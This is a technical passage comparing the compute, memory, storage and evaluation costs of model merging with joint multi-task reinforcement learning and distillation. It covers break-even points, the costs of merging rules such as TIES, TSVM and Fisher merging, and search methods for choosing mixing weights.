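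Training the source models took 11% fewer GPU-hours at 8B than at 4B, probably because the 8B model wrote shorter answers. Under the $6PD$ rule, the 8B models would have needed twice as much compute for the same number of tokens, since they have twice as many weights. From 4B to 8B, coding fell from 1,435 to 670 GPU-hours, while instruction following rose from 412 to 633.

*When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found no detectable difference in quality between merges of two specialists and a joint run on the same data, using tasks that require operating apps. The starting model completed 6.6% of the tasks. The trained models completed between 12% and 16%, with no significant difference among them. With success rates this low, the test could easily miss a gap that a developer would care about.

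### Where the averages hide a loss

At 4B, the instruction-following source model scored 49.0 on IFBench, the merged model 41.0, and the joint model 39.8. Merging and joint training each lost close to half of the gain from separate training, for different reasons.

Wu and colleagues explain the merge's loss by the geometry of the task vectors. They measured the cosine of the angle between each pair of vectors in a middle layer, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. The mathematics and science vectors had a cosine of 0.022 in the 4B model and 0.051 in the 8B model. No pair that included instruction following or agent tasks had a cosine with an absolute value above 0.0023.

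If the vectors are at right angles, the merged update contains 0.6 of each source model's change, and the other models' changes add nothing in that direction. The merge kept 57% of the IFBench gain at 4B and 66% at 8B, close to the 60% expected from this simplification. The mathematics and science updates are scaled down by the same factor, but training in either domain also improves the other. At 4B, the mathematics source model scored 61.8 on a science benchmark, nearly matching the science source model's 62.2. The merged model also beat the mathematics source model on competition problems.

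Even the largest of these cosines corresponds to an angle of 87 degrees. Random directions in a layer with about a hundred million weights would be even closer to 90 degrees, so the alignment isn't due to chance, but it is not obvious that such a small overlap causes the transfer.

The joint run scored lower than the source model on instruction following because it trained on only about 19,500 instruction-following prompts, half as many. It also trained on fewer mathematics prompts (25,800 against 38,400), yet at 8B it scored 6.5 and 7.3 points higher than the source model on two years of a mathematics competition. Training on reasoning in the other domains evidently made up for the smaller number of mathematics prompts.

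Distillation avoided most of the IFBench loss but added 14% to 19% to the compute used to train the source models. That might be worthwhile for a developer who cares about instruction following, although the total at 4B was almost twice the compute needed for joint training.

The methods barely differed in other respects. On the 4B model, none of them scored below the starting model on factual recall or on questions about long documents. With 32 attempts at each competition problem, all three lost their measurable advantage over the starting model, which suggests that they had made correct answers more frequent without enabling the model to solve new problems.

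Wu and colleagues also trained a second set of source models with LoRA. These came within 1.4 points of the fully fine-tuned ones on every benchmark, and merging them lowered the average score by about one point (62.7 at 4B and 52.8 at 8B). The paper gives GPU-hours only for full fine-tuning, because generating answers takes most of the time in each step and LoRA mainly saves memory. LoRA therefore changes the comparison with joint training only slightly when the source models are trained with reinforcement learning.

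### Measured costs with human preferences

Both studies with detailed costs use verifiable rewards to improve capabilities. None of these rewards measures harmlessness, and the domains conflict little. A mathematics prompt receives only a mathematics reward, so adding domains means adding prompts. With human preferences, however, every answer can be judged on both helpfulness and harmlessness, so a joint run can apply all the rewards to the same answers. The joint run then need not last longer than a single source run, and $N$ source runs should take about $N$ times as much compute as the joint run.

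The best measurement comes from *Rewards-in-Context* (2024), which trained Llama-2 7B as an assistant with PPO and two rewards. Five joint runs took 1,477 GPU-hours, or 295 each, though two of them gave all the weight to one reward and so were really source runs. The two source runs for merging, each trained on a single reward, took 623 GPU-hours, or 311 each. One balanced model therefore took 295 GPU-hours by joint training and 623 by merging. The jointly trained model was also better by the paper's reward scores, since joint training consistently gave a better Pareto front than rewarded soups.

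Zhang, Jiang and Yang (2025), in *MOSLIM*, report a similar compute ratio for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. Training three 7-billion-parameter source models took 400 GPU-hours in total, and one joint run took 196, about 50% more than the average source run. Scoring every answer with three reward models, each the same size as the policy, probably explains much of the increase.

The exception is *UC-MOA*, which used the same model and assistant task as *Rewards-in-Context*. Ten joint runs took 726.5 GPU-hours and two source runs took 69.5, an average of about 73 per joint run and 35 per source run. For summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 22 and 8. On these figures, a soup takes less compute than a joint run even for a single trade-off. A second reward model would add to the joint run's GPU-hours, but is unlikely to have doubled them, because the reward models for the assistant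 task were versions of GPT-2, far smaller than the policy. The paper doesn't break the hours down by run, and it counts the hours each method needed to reach its reported performance, so the runs may have differed in length.

All three papers measured these costs as baselines for their own methods, so there was little incentive to make either joint training or soups efficient. *Rewards-in-Context* and *MOSLIM* still deserve more weight than *UC-MOA*, because their results match what one would expect from the structure of the training.

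### The break-even point

Let $E$ be the cost of training all the source models and $J$ the cost of one joint run. A developer who wants $m$ trade-offs pays about $E$ for merging, ignoring the small cost of the merges, and $mJ$ for joint training. Merging is cheaper when

$$m > \frac{E}{J}.$$

| Measurement | Source models | $E$ (GPU-hours) | $J$ (GPU-hours) | $E/J$ | Merging is cheaper from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
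| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4B | 5 | 15,779 | 10,051 | 1.57 | 2 trade-offs |
| Wu and colleagues, 4B | 5 | 5,220 | 3,042 | 1.72 | 2 trade-offs |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | 5 | 4,670 | 3,138 | 1.49 | 2 trade-offs |
| *Rewards-in-Context*, assistant | 2 | 623 | 295 | 2.11 | 3 trade-offs |
| Zhang and colleagues, 7B | 3 | 400 | 196 | 2.04 | 3 trade-offs |
| *UC-MOA*, assistant | 2 | 69.5 | 72.7 | 0.96 | 1 trade-off |
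| *UC-MOA*, Reddit summaries | 2 | 15.9 | 21.7 | 0.73 | 1 trade-off |

In the two studies with verifiable rewards, joint training uses less training compute when only one trade-off is wanted, but merging uses less from the second trade-off on. Merging gains the advantage this early, even though each merge draws on five source models, because the joint runs were long. They took 800 steps in one study and 1,000 in the other, compared with 300 and 400 for each source model.

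The researchers chose these step counts, and the compute saved depends on them. If Wu and colleagues had given their 4B joint run all 1,500 steps the source models used in total, it would have taken about 5,700 GPU-hours at its measured rate per step, more than the source models took. A joint run uses less compute in these studies only because it can stop early, which is possible only if training on one domain improves performance in others or if the developer accepts less training in some of them.

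The calculation also assumes that each new joint run starts from scratch and that merges at other settings are as good as the joint models they replace. The two studies with verifiable rewards each compared one data mixture with merges of the same five source models. Neither trained joint models for other trade-offs, so the studies support the break-even point for compute but provide little evidence about quality beyond the first trade-off.

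Distillation raises the threshold because each new trade-off needs another distillation run, at cost $F$. It beats joint training only when $m > E/(J-F)$. The minimum is still two trade-offs with the figures in *To Mix or To Merge*, but three with those of Wu and colleagues at both sizes.

Reusing existing source models lowers $E$. A developer who could download the mathematics and coding models in the 4B experiment would have to train only the other three, which would take 1,961 GPU-hours. Merging would then take less compute than the 3,042-hour joint run, even to produce a single merged model.

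### What GPU-hours leave out

A developer who wants to finish sooner may prefer five source runs to one joint run, even if they use more compute in total, because the source runs can run at the same time. Suppose each 4B run in Wu and colleagues' experiment uses 32 processors. The joint run takes 95 hours. The five source runs take 163 hours one after another, but with five sets of 32 processors they all finish within 57 hours.

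This comparison gives the source runs five times as much hardware. The joint run would finish in 19 hours if it could use all 160 processors with perfect efficiency, but it can't, because each step has to wait for the previous one and a long answer takes time to generate however many processors are used. If each step takes at least five minutes, for example, 800 joint steps take at least 67 hours, while source runs of 300 steps can all finish in 25. Parallel training therefore helps most when a developer has more processors than one run can use well. On a small, fixed cluster, the joint run finishes first.

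Separate runs also make it easier to improve one part of a model later. *Train Separately, Merge Together* (2026) combines source models as components of a larger network rather than averaging their weights, but its argument about training compute also applies to weight averaging. A developer who adds domains one at a time needs one new source run for each. Joint training has to process the old domains again at every addition, so its total compute grows with the square of the number of domains. For example, if five domains need equal compute for their source runs, and each joint run uses 60% of the compute of the source runs it replaces, adding the domains one by one takes five source runs with merging and the equivalent of nine with repeated joint training.

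Whether separate training uses less compute for a single upgrade depends on the domain. In the 4B experiment, a new instruction-following model takes 412 GPU-hours to train, which brings the total with the original five models to 5,632, compared with 6,084 for two joint runs. A new mathematics model takes 1,824 and brings the total to 7,044, more than the two joint runs. The developer could instead continue training the joint model on the new data alone, but that risks damaging its other abilities. Wu and colleagues' instruction-following model, for example, lost 9.8 points on tool use at 4B. *Train Separately, Merge Together* mentions safety as a particular worry, because safety has no verifiable training data and erodes when mathematics and coding runs come afterwards. Separate training has its own drawback, since a new base model means retraining every source model.

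A team may also choose separate runs when it wants only one model. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a language model that a company hosts for its own staff. Long training in a single domain made the model noticeably worse on general benchmarks. The developers tried joint training on instruction following and function calling, but settled on training three source models from one checkpoint and merging them.

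The GPU-hours for the joint run don't include a search for a good data mixture, because Wu and colleagues took their proportions from *To Mix or To Merge*. Their IFBench results suggest that 19% was too little for instruction following. Correcting this with a second full run would bring joint training to 6,084 GPU-hours at 4B, more than the 5,220 for all the source models. Shorter trials could keep the total within 5,220. A single joint run takes 2,178 fewer GPU-hours than the source models, enough for about 570 more steps of joint training, or five trials of a little over 100 steps each.

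## What the merge itself costs in arithmetic, memory and storage

The break-even points above exclude the resources used by the merge itself. This makes little difference for plain averaging, since the arithmetic takes seconds and reading the files takes minutes. Other merging rules need much more work, and some can need as much memory as training.

### Arithmetic and file sizes

Averaging $N$ source models with $P$ weights each takes one multiplication and one addition per weight per model, or about $2NP$ operations. Training each of them on $T$ tokens takes about $6NPT$ in total, so the ratio is

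$$\frac{2NP}{6NPT} = \frac{1}{3T}.$$

$N$ and $P$ both cancel, so whatever the size of the models, the merge takes as much arithmetic as training each source model on a third of a token. In the earlier example of two 7-billion-parameter source models and 100,000 comparisons, the merge takes $2.8 \times 10^{10}$ operations and training takes 150 million times as many.

The ratio is a little higher for mixture-of-experts models, because training compute depends only on the weights active for each token, while a merge has to cover every weight. DeepSeek-V2, for example, has 236 billion weights, of which 21 billion are active for each token, according to Song and Zheng. Merging it takes as much arithmetic as training on about four tokens, which is still negligible.

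Moving the data takes longer than the arithmetic. A weight in the usual 16-bit format occupies two bytes, so merging five source models with their base requires reading 12 bytes and doing about 12 operations per weight. Processors can do far more operations per second than a disk can deliver bytes. The table assumes a disk that reads and writes 1 gigabyte per second and a processor that does 100 billion operations per second, both modest for a server.

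| | 8 billion weights | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16 GB | 140 GB | 2 TB |
| Base and five source models | 96 GB | 840 GB | 12 TB |
| Reading all six | 96 seconds | 14 minutes | 3 hours 20 minutes |
| Arithmetic | 1 second | 8 seconds | 2 minutes |
| Writing the merged model | 16 seconds | 2 minutes | 33 minutes |

A developer who wants only one trade-off can delete the source models after the merge. Keeping them for later mixes takes less space than keeping a jointly trained model for every trade-off. At 70 billion weights, two source models occupy 280 GB, compared with 1.54 TB for eleven joint models. The developer doesn't have to store the merged models, because recreating one takes a few minutes of reading and arithmetic.

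These figures cover only the weights. Training also keeps running averages for every weight, called optimiser states, and needs them to resume after a pause. *LLMTailor* (2026) notes that MergeKit, the most popular merging tool, does not handle optimiser states. This keeps the files small, but further training of the merged model has to start with a fresh optimiser.

### Merging LoRA adapters

LoRA adapters shrink the files to a small fraction of this size. Suppose each adapter has 0.5% as many weights as the base, which is about what a rank of 16 gives when LoRA adapts every matrix in the layers of an 8-billion-parameter model. Five adapters then occupy 0.4 GB at 8 billion weights, 3.5 GB at 70 billion and 50 GB at a trillion. With one copy of the base, the totals are 16.4 GB, 143.5 GB and 2.05 TB, just over a sixth of the totals for full models. Reading the base and adapters takes 16 seconds,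 2.4 minutes and 34 minutes. At the same rank, adapters would be even smaller relative to larger models, because a matrix grows with the square of its width while its adapter grows only in proportion to the width.

The arithmetic goes up, though. The exact merge of several adapters is $\sum_i \lambda_i B_i A_i$, and averaging the $A$ and $B$ matrices separately gives a different result. For two adapters with equal mixing weights, it gives

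$$\tfrac{1}{4}(B_1 + B_2)(A_1 + A_2) = \tfrac{1}{4}(B_1A_1 + B_2A_2 + B_1A_2 + B_2A_1),$$

where the last two terms combine half of one adapter with half of the other and correspond to nothing that either run learned. Multiplying out each $B_iA_i$ takes about $2r$ operations per weight of the full matrix. At rank 16 that is 32 operations, compared with 2 for averaging full models. For five adapters on an 8-billion-parameter base, the total is $1.3 \times 10^{12}$ operations, or 13 seconds on the processor assumed above.

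A developer can skip even this step by placing the matrices $\lambda_i B_i$ side by side and stacking the matrices $A_i$ vertically, which produces a single adapter that makes exactly the merged change. This adapter has rank $Nr$, so it is as large as all the source adapters combined.

### Peak memory

A merge never needs whole models in memory. The program works on one tensor (a named block of weights, such as a single matrix) at a time. It reads that tensor from the base and from each source model, combines the copies, writes the result to disk and frees the memory. With $N$ source models, it holds at most $N+1$ copies of the largest tensor plus the result. In Llama-3.1-8B, the largest tensor is the table that stores 4,096 numbers for each of 128,256 tokens, and it takes about 1.05 GB. Merging five source models therefore needs about 7.4 GB for this table, and under 1 GB for any matrix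 inside the layers.

According to *Arcee's MergeKit* (Goddard, Siriwardhana and colleagues, 2024), MergeKit does this by representing a merge as a graph of operations, scheduling them to keep as little as possible in memory at any time, and discarding each intermediate result once no later operation needs it. The paper says this lets the tool run on a laptop with no GPU and limited memory. Arcee AI's *mergekit* documentation gives 8 GB as the minimum for a merge on a GPU, close to the estimate above. MergeKit finds tensors by name, so splitting a large model across many files shouldn't raise the memory it needs.

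Training takes far more memory than merging. With Adam, the usual optimiser, full fine-tuning typically takes 16 bytes per weight: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a more precise copy of the weight and 8 for two running averages. Activations, the intermediate results used in the backward pass, take additional memory. A frozen model of the same size, such as a reference or reward model, adds 2 bytes per weight. PPO's value model trains alongside the policy, so it adds another 16 bytes per weight.

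| | Bytes per weight | 8 billion weights | 70 billion | 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 16 | 128 GB | 1.12 TB | 16 TB |
| DPO | 18 | 144 GB | 1.26 TB | 18 TB |
| PPO, one reward model | 36 | 288 GB | 2.52 TB | 36 TB |
| PPO, two reward models | 38 | 304 GB | 2.66 TB | 38 TB |
| Careless merge of five source models | 14 | 112 GB | 980 GB | 14 TB |

The last row is for a program that holds the base, all five source models and the result in memory at once. Even that takes less memory than supervised fine-tuning, and the program can use a server's ordinary memory, which is cheaper than a GPU's.

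A developer who trains the source models still needs enough memory for training, regardless of how much the merge uses. Merging lowers peak memory only slightly compared with joint training, because each source run loads only its own reward model. With two objectives and reward models as large as the policy, the peak is 36 bytes per weight instead of 38. LoRA lowers it much more, since the frozen base takes 2 bytes per weight and the adapter adds less than 0.1. At 8 billion weights, the total is about 17 GB before activations.

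Someone who downloads finished source models needs no memory for training, and can merge the models into a new 8-billion-parameter model on a machine far too small to train one.

### Averaging, TIES and DARE

The simplest rules treat each weight on its own. Task arithmetic takes slightly more operations than averaging because it includes the base.

TIES adds three steps, which Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, describe as follows:

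1. In each layer, keep only the largest changes in each task vector (the top 10% in their experiments) and set the rest to zero.
2. For each weight, decide whether the remaining changes point mostly up or mostly down, and discard those that point the other way.
3. Average what is left, scale it and add it to the base.

In the earlier table, the helpful run raised weight 3 by 0.4 and the harmless run lowered it by 0.2. If trimming removes neither change, TIES keeps the increase and drops the decrease. Steps 2 and 3 need only a few operations per weight. Step 1 finds a cut-off among millions of numbers, which takes about $NP \log P$ operations with sorting and roughly $NP$ with a faster selection method.

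DARE drops a share $p$ of the changes in each task vector at random, so it needs no cut-off. It multiplies the remaining changes by $1/(1-p)$ to keep the expected total the same. With $p = 0.9$, one change in ten remains, at ten times its original size. The amount of computation grows as $NP$.

Model Stock, another simple rule, averages the source models and then moves the result back towards the base. The share of the average that it keeps is

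$$t = \frac{N\cos\theta}{1+(N-1)\cos\theta},$$

where $\theta$ is the mean angle between the source models' changes. Computing the angle for every pair makes the work grow with $N^2P$, though twelve models still have only 66 pairs. For five source models with an average cosine of 0.02, similar to the mathematics and science vectors that Wu and colleagues measured, $t$ is about 0.09, so the merged model is 91% base.

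*MergePipe* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) timed three of these rules on Llama-3.1-8B, using a server with two processors, a solid-state disk and no GPU. The tests ran with the operating system's file cache turned off, so every merge had to read its files from disk.

| Source models | Data read | Averaging | DARE | TIES |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32 GB | 31 seconds | 79 seconds | 404 seconds |
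| 8 | 71–79 GB | 136 seconds | 99 seconds | 614 seconds |
| 20 | 171–174 GB | 363 seconds | 464 seconds | 1,204 seconds |

The slowest merge took 20 minutes on a machine with no GPU, which supports treating the merge's compute as negligible next to thousands of GPU-hours of training. The data read for 20 models was only about half the size of 20 full copies, probably because some of the source models were stored more compactly. Merging full copies might take up to twice as long.

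Wang and colleagues conclude that reading the source models takes most of the merging time, but their timings only partly support this. With two source models, all three rules read the same 32 GB, yet TIES took 13 times as long as averaging. Computation must account for the extra six minutes, most likely the step of finding the cut-offs.

The MergePipe system reads only the parts of the source models that it ranks as most important, up to a limit the user sets. With eight models, this cut the time for a TIES merge from 614 seconds to 51. When averaging 20 models, it cut the data read by 98% but the time by only 7%, so something other than reading must have taken up most of the roughly six-minute merge.

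Skipping parts of the source models also changes the result. *Access Sets Matter* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proves that for averaging with fixed mixing weights, the error is no larger than the combined size of the omitted changes. The guarantee doesn't extend to TIES or DARE, where leaving out one model can alter how the rule treats the others. In a test with 20 versions of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, halving the amount of data read moved the merged weights by less than 0.1% of their size and hardly changed benchmark scores. However, fine-tuning changes weights very little, so 0.1% of the full weights could be a large part of what the source models learned. The paper also didn't test quality with less than half the data read, though its speed tests with 20 models read only about 2%.

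This approximation saves a few minutes on a single merge, which is little reason to accept it. It could be worthwhile for a team that merges hundreds of times while searching for good mixing weights.

### Rules that decompose whole matrices

Singular-value methods treat each weight matrix as a whole and use singular value decomposition, which rewrites a matrix as a sum of simple patterns ordered from strongest to weakest. The strongest patterns in a task vector should carry most of what the source model learned, and patterns from different source models may overlap and interfere.

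TSVM (also called TSV-Merge) works through the network one matrix at a time:

1. Decompose each source model's task vector.
2. Keep the strongest $1/N$ of the patterns from each.
3. Adjust the patterns so that those from different source models are at right angles, which takes two more decompositions.
4. Add the adjusted patterns together, and add the sum to the base.

Decomposing a $d \times d$ matrix takes roughly $20d^3$ operations, or $20d$ per weight. At a width of 4,096, this is about 80,000 operations per weight, compared with two for averaging. TSVM does $N+2$ decompositions per matrix, so it takes about $20(N+2)dP$ operations in total, or $4.6 \times 10^{15}$ for five source models with 8 billion weights each. This would take about 13 hours on the processor assumed above and eight minutes on a GPU that sustained 10 trillion operations per second.

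The size of the model no longer cancels completely. If $T_{\text{all}}$ is the number of training tokens for all the source models together, the merge takes

$$\frac{20(N+2)dP}{6PT_{\text{all}}} \approx \frac{3.3\,(N+2)\,d}{T_{\text{all}}}$$

of the training compute. With five source models and 100 million tokens in all, the share is about 0.1% at 8 billion weights and 0.2% at 70 billion, where matrices are typically twice as wide. It would matter only for very wide models with very little training.

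Two related rules, Iso-C and Subspace Boosting, need only one decomposition per matrix however many source models there are, because they decompose the merged change instead of each task vector. Iso-C adds the task vectors and gives all the patterns in the sum the same strength, while Subspace Boosting strengthens the weakest patterns. Every method in this family needs much less computation with LoRA adapters, because a task vector of rank 16 has only 16 patterns, and a program can find them from $A$ and $B$ without decomposing the full matrix.

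RESM, which Yang and colleagues designed for merging models trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, modifies TSVM in two ways. For each row of a task vector, it computes the mean and standard deviation of the sizes of the changes and picks out changes more than three standard deviations above the mean. A source model's share of these large changes in a layer sets how strongly its patterns count there. RESM also replaces the fixed number of patterns with

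$$k = \lfloor d\,(0.2 + 0.6\,\Omega) \rfloor,$$

where $\Omega$ is the share of changes in the layer smaller than 0.1. A layer can thus keep between 20% and 80% of its patterns. The extra steps take only a few operations per weight, so RESM takes about as long as TSVM. If the threshold of 0.1 applies to the raw changes, however, $\Omega$ will be close to 1 almost everywhere, because fine-tuning usually changes weights by far less than that. Nearly every layer would then keep about 80%, and the choice would hardly adapt at all.

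*Meet MergeKit v0.1* (Goddard and Atkins, 2025) announced a multi-GPU option with a "near-linear speedup" for all merging rules, but gave no timings. The claim is more plausible for decompositions, where extra GPUs should help, than for averaging, which is limited more by disk speed.

### Rules that run the models

The remaining rules require running the models on example inputs. This adds computation, but it affects memory more, because a program can no longer work through the files one tensor at a time without loading a whole model.

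Fisher merging gives each weight in each source model its own importance $F_i$, the average squared gradient over a set of examples. The merged weight is

$$\theta = \frac{\sum_i F_i\,\theta_i}{\sum_i F_i}.$$

A source model therefore has more influence on the weights that matter most to its own task. Estimating $F_i$ takes a forward and a backward pass over the examples, as in training. Memory has to hold the weights, their gradients and the running total of squared gradients, which together take about 8 bytes per weight.

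RegMean chooses merged weights whose outputs, layer by layer, are as close as possible to those of the source models. If $X_i$ contains the inputs that reach a layer when source model $i$ processes its own examples, and $G_i = X_i^\top X_i$, the merged matrix is

$$W = \Big(\sum_i G_i\Big)^{-1} \sum_i G_i W_i.$$

This needs no backward pass. Goddard and colleagues note that the owners of the source models can also keep their training data private, since they need to share only the matrices $G_i$. For Llama-3.1-8B, the matrices for a single source model hold about as many numbers as the model itself.

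Other methods learn the mixing weights by gradient descent and leave the models' own weights frozen. AdaMerging adjusts one mixing weight per source model, or one per layer, until the merged model makes confident predictions on unlabelled inputs. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Merging*, object that a model can become confident and wrong. Their method instead trains the mixing weights so that the merged model matches each source model's internal states and output probabilities on that source model's kind of input. It needs only 5 to 10 unlabelled examples per task and up to five passes over them. A penalty keeps the mixing weights close to their starting values, which come from ordinary task arithmetic, so the developer must first find good task-arithmetic weights.

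Learning a few hundred mixing weights from 10 examples takes little computation but a lot of memory. Each step rebuilds the merged model from the base and all the task vectors, then computes a gradient for every model parameter to update the mixing weights. A straightforward implementation holds $N+3$ copies of the model: the base, $N$ task vectors, the merged model and the gradients. With five source models, that is 16 bytes per parameter, the same as full fine-tuning with Adam, and each further source model adds 2 bytes. The experiments used eight 32 GB GPUs to merge models with up to about 7 billion parameters.

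The estimates below are for five source models with 8 billion weights each, trained on 100 million tokens in total. They assume 200 examples per source model for Fisher merging and RegMean, 10 for Expert Merging, and 1,000 tokens per example.

| Rule | Operations | Share of training compute | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | 8 × 10¹⁰ | under 0.00001% | one tensor at a time |
| Iso-C | 7 × 10¹⁴ | 0.01% | one matrix at a time |
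| TSVM, RESM | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 0.1% | one matrix at a time |
| Expert Merging | 1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.3% | 128 GB |
| RegMean | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 0.7% | about 50 GB |
| Fisher merging | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1% | 64 GB |

For a developer who has just trained five source models, any of these rules adds little to the compute already used, and the training machines have enough memory. Someone who downloaded the source models did no training to compare the merge with, and a rule that needs 128 GB of GPU memory removes much of the advantage of merging on a small machine. They may lose little by using a simple rule such as task arithmetic. When Hitit and colleagues merged up to twelve publicly available models, it was the only one of six rules that reliably improved on the base model.

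## What it costs to choose the mixing weights and test the result

A developer can merge models in minutes but can't tell from the weights whether the result is good. Testing dozens of candidate merges on every objective can take days.

### The cost of testing candidates

At about $2P$ operations for each token generated or read, testing $K$ candidates on $Q$ prompts, with $T$ tokens for each prompt and answer, takes about

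$$K\,Q\,T\,\Big(2P + \sum_j 2P_j\Big)$$

operations, where $P$ is the size of the language model and $P_j$ that of the reward model for objective $j$. The formula assumes that every reward model reads every answer. If a program checks the answers instead, the second term almost disappears, but objectives such as mathematics and coding need separate prompts, so $Q$ grows with the number of objectives.

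Suppose a developer has three objectives, three reward models as large as the language model, and 1,000 prompts with 1,000 tokens each. A grid of mixing weights in steps of 0.1 has 66 candidates. The table assumes that a GPU sustains 100 trillion operations per second when generating and 400 trillion when scoring, because a model generates tokens one at a time but can process a whole answer at once.

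| | 8 billion weights | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Generating the answers for one candidate | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ |
| Scoring them on three objectives | 4.8 × 10¹⁶ | 4.2 × 10¹⁷ |
| All 66 candidates | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 3.7 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPU-hours for all 66 | 5 | 45 |
| GPU-hours with 10,000 tokens per prompt | 51 | 449 |

The last row is closer to what a model that reasons at length would need. For a model with 70 billion weights, the work would take a server with eight GPUs 56 hours.

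Whether this is a lot of compute depends on how the developer trained the source models. The 51 GPU-hours for an 8B model are about 1% of the 4,670 GPU-hours that Wu and colleagues used to train five source models with reinforcement learning. But training with DPO on 100 million tokens would take only about 4.4 GPU-hours at the speed assumed for scoring, so even the test with short answers would use more compute than the training.

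Using fewer prompts saves compute but makes the choice less reliable. If a model gets half the answers right, its measured score has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points on 1,000 prompts and 5 points on 100. The best score in a search also tends to be too high, because luck helps determine which candidate wins. If all 66 candidates were equally good and their errors were independent, the winner's score would be almost 4 points too high on 1,000 prompts and about 12 points too high on 100. The real bias is smaller because all the candidates answer the same prompts, but the developer still needs fresh prompts for a final test.

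### Preferences, grids and random samples

Skipping the search and using the user's reward weights as mixing weights takes the least compute. Rame and colleagues found that this worked in image captioning. In *MAP*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured how much accuracy it can lose. They merged image classifiers for 20 random sets of preferences and averaged the accuracies, weighted by preference. Using the preferences directly gave 69.2% for two tasks, compared with 70.7% for the searched weights. For eight tasks, the figures were 68.2% and 73.0%.

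Part of that gap probably comes from scale. Preferences add up to one, so with eight tasks each task vector is multiplied by an eighth on average, while the search could multiply each one by anything from 0 to 1.

A grid search tests values of each setting at regular intervals. The developer can run all the candidates in parallel and has to score them only once, because a merge's scores don't depend on who will use it. To serve another user, the developer only has to look up a different row in the results. But grids become impractical when the merge has more settings. If each of four blocks of layers has its own mixing weights, three objectives give $66^4$ combinations, or about 19 million.

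Rame and colleagues' recipe draws mixing weights at random. However many objectives there are, 59 random samples have a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 5% of all settings. This is useful only if the best 5% are nearly as good as the optimum, which may not be true when good settings are rare.

### Fitting a surface to a few merges

MAP tries to predict the scores of merges that nobody has tested:

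1. Sample some sets of mixing weights, and merge and score a model for each.
2. For each objective $n$, fit a quadratic function of the mixing weights, $\tilde M_n(\lambda) = e_n + b_n^\top \lambda + \tfrac12 \lambda^\top A_n \lambda$, to the scores.
3. Search the quadratics for the Pareto front, which takes almost no compute because no language model has to run.
4. Merge and test a few of the predicted points.

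Li and colleagues call the result an "amortized" Pareto front because a fixed number of evaluations covers the whole front. Like Rame and colleagues, they justify the quadratic by noting that the models are close together. The task vectors in their image model were 1% to 2% of the size of the base weights. For accuracies, which can't exceed 100%, they pass the quadratic through a logistic function.

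With $N$ objectives, each quadratic has $(N+1)(N+2)/2$ coefficients. The developer needs at least that many merges, and more to average out noise, but can use the same merges for all the objectives.

| Objectives | Grid, steps of 0.1 | Coefficients per quadratic | Merges tested for MAP | Merges tested in direct search | MAP's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11 | 6 | 30 | 200 | 50% |
| 3 | 66 | 10 | 50 | 300 | 47% |
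| 4 | 286 | 15 | 60 | 300 | 51% |
| 5 | 1,001 | 21 | 85 | 500 | 53% |
| 8 | 19,448 | 45 | 250 | 1,000 | 66% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which a point on MAP's front beat a point on the direct search's front on one objective, so 50% is a tie. For two and three tasks, MAP roughly matched direct search with about 85% fewer merges. Its lead at eight tasks is weaker evidence, because the direct search's 1,000 merges cover eight dimensions very thinly. The quadratics also fitted worse with eight tasks, explaining 87% of the variation in scores compared with 95% or more for two to four tasks.

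A developer with two objectives whose mixing weights add up to one doesn't need MAP, because the full grid has only 11 points. MAP starts to help at three objectives. But if each objective has its own prompts, the number of benchmark runs rises faster than the number of merges, from 60 runs for two objectives (30 merges × 2) to 2,000 for eight (250 merges × 8).

The evidence for language models is limited. Li and colleagues merged them only in pairs: French with Arabic, Chinese with Japanese, and mathematics with code. The languages hardly conflicted, so the fronts for the language pairs contained few points. These results don't show that a quadratic would fit three conflicting alignment objectives equally well.

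A nested version merges eight models in pairs, then merges the results in pairs until one remains, so it runs seven small searches instead of one large one. Li and colleagues report a 250-fold speedup. However, the developer has to set the preferences at each stage and so can't choose a trade-off later.

### Evolutionary search

An evolutionary search scores a population of random candidates, then creates the next generation by altering and combining the best ones. Akiba and colleagues used CMA-ES, which draws candidates from a bell-shaped distribution and shifts it towards the best scorers after every round. Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025) point out in *AP-BMM* that Akiba and colleagues combined their objectives into a single score, so the search looks for one trade-off rather than a Pareto front.

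Other evolutionary algorithms spread their population along the Pareto front, but they need many evaluations. Li and colleagues ran one of them, MOEA/D, on two tasks with a population of 50 for 20 generations. They count 2,500 evaluations, compared with 60 for MAP. Those settings should give 2,000 evaluations (50 candidates × 20 generations × 2 tasks), but MAP needs over 95% fewer by either count.

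Researchers have also tried to reduce the compute needed for each evaluation. *Model Merging* (2026) describes an evolutionary search that scores candidates on a small subset of the test data and uses the results to estimate their full scores. Song and Zheng mention a similar approach that tests candidates in increasingly thorough stages, and a method called MERGE3 that makes evolutionary search feasible on consumer GPUs. They still say that a search at 7 billion parameters takes more compute than merging rules that need no data.

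### Bayesian search

Bayesian optimisation uses all the earlier results to pick each new candidate. It fits a statistical model to them that predicts every objective's score for any mixing weights, and the uncertainty of each prediction. It then picks the candidate with the largest expected improvement to the front, tests it, and refits the model.

Agarwal, Bonagiri and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization for Model Merging*, compared Bayesian optimization with random search on Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. The objectives were instruction following and mathematics, with code as a third in some tests. They searched on 30% of each benchmark and tested the results on the other 70%. Each Bayesian run tried 100 merges in addition to a starting set of at least 4 to 18, while random search tried 100 in total. This slightly favours the Bayesian method.

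Bayesian search had a larger advantage over random search when the merge had more settings. The comparison used hypervolume, the size of the region under the front, where higher is better. With two models and one mixing weight, Bayesian search scored 0.104 and random search 0.102 on Llama, while random search was slightly ahead on Qwen. With three Llama models and separate mixing weights for four blocks of layers, Bayesian search scored 0.063 and random search 0.029.

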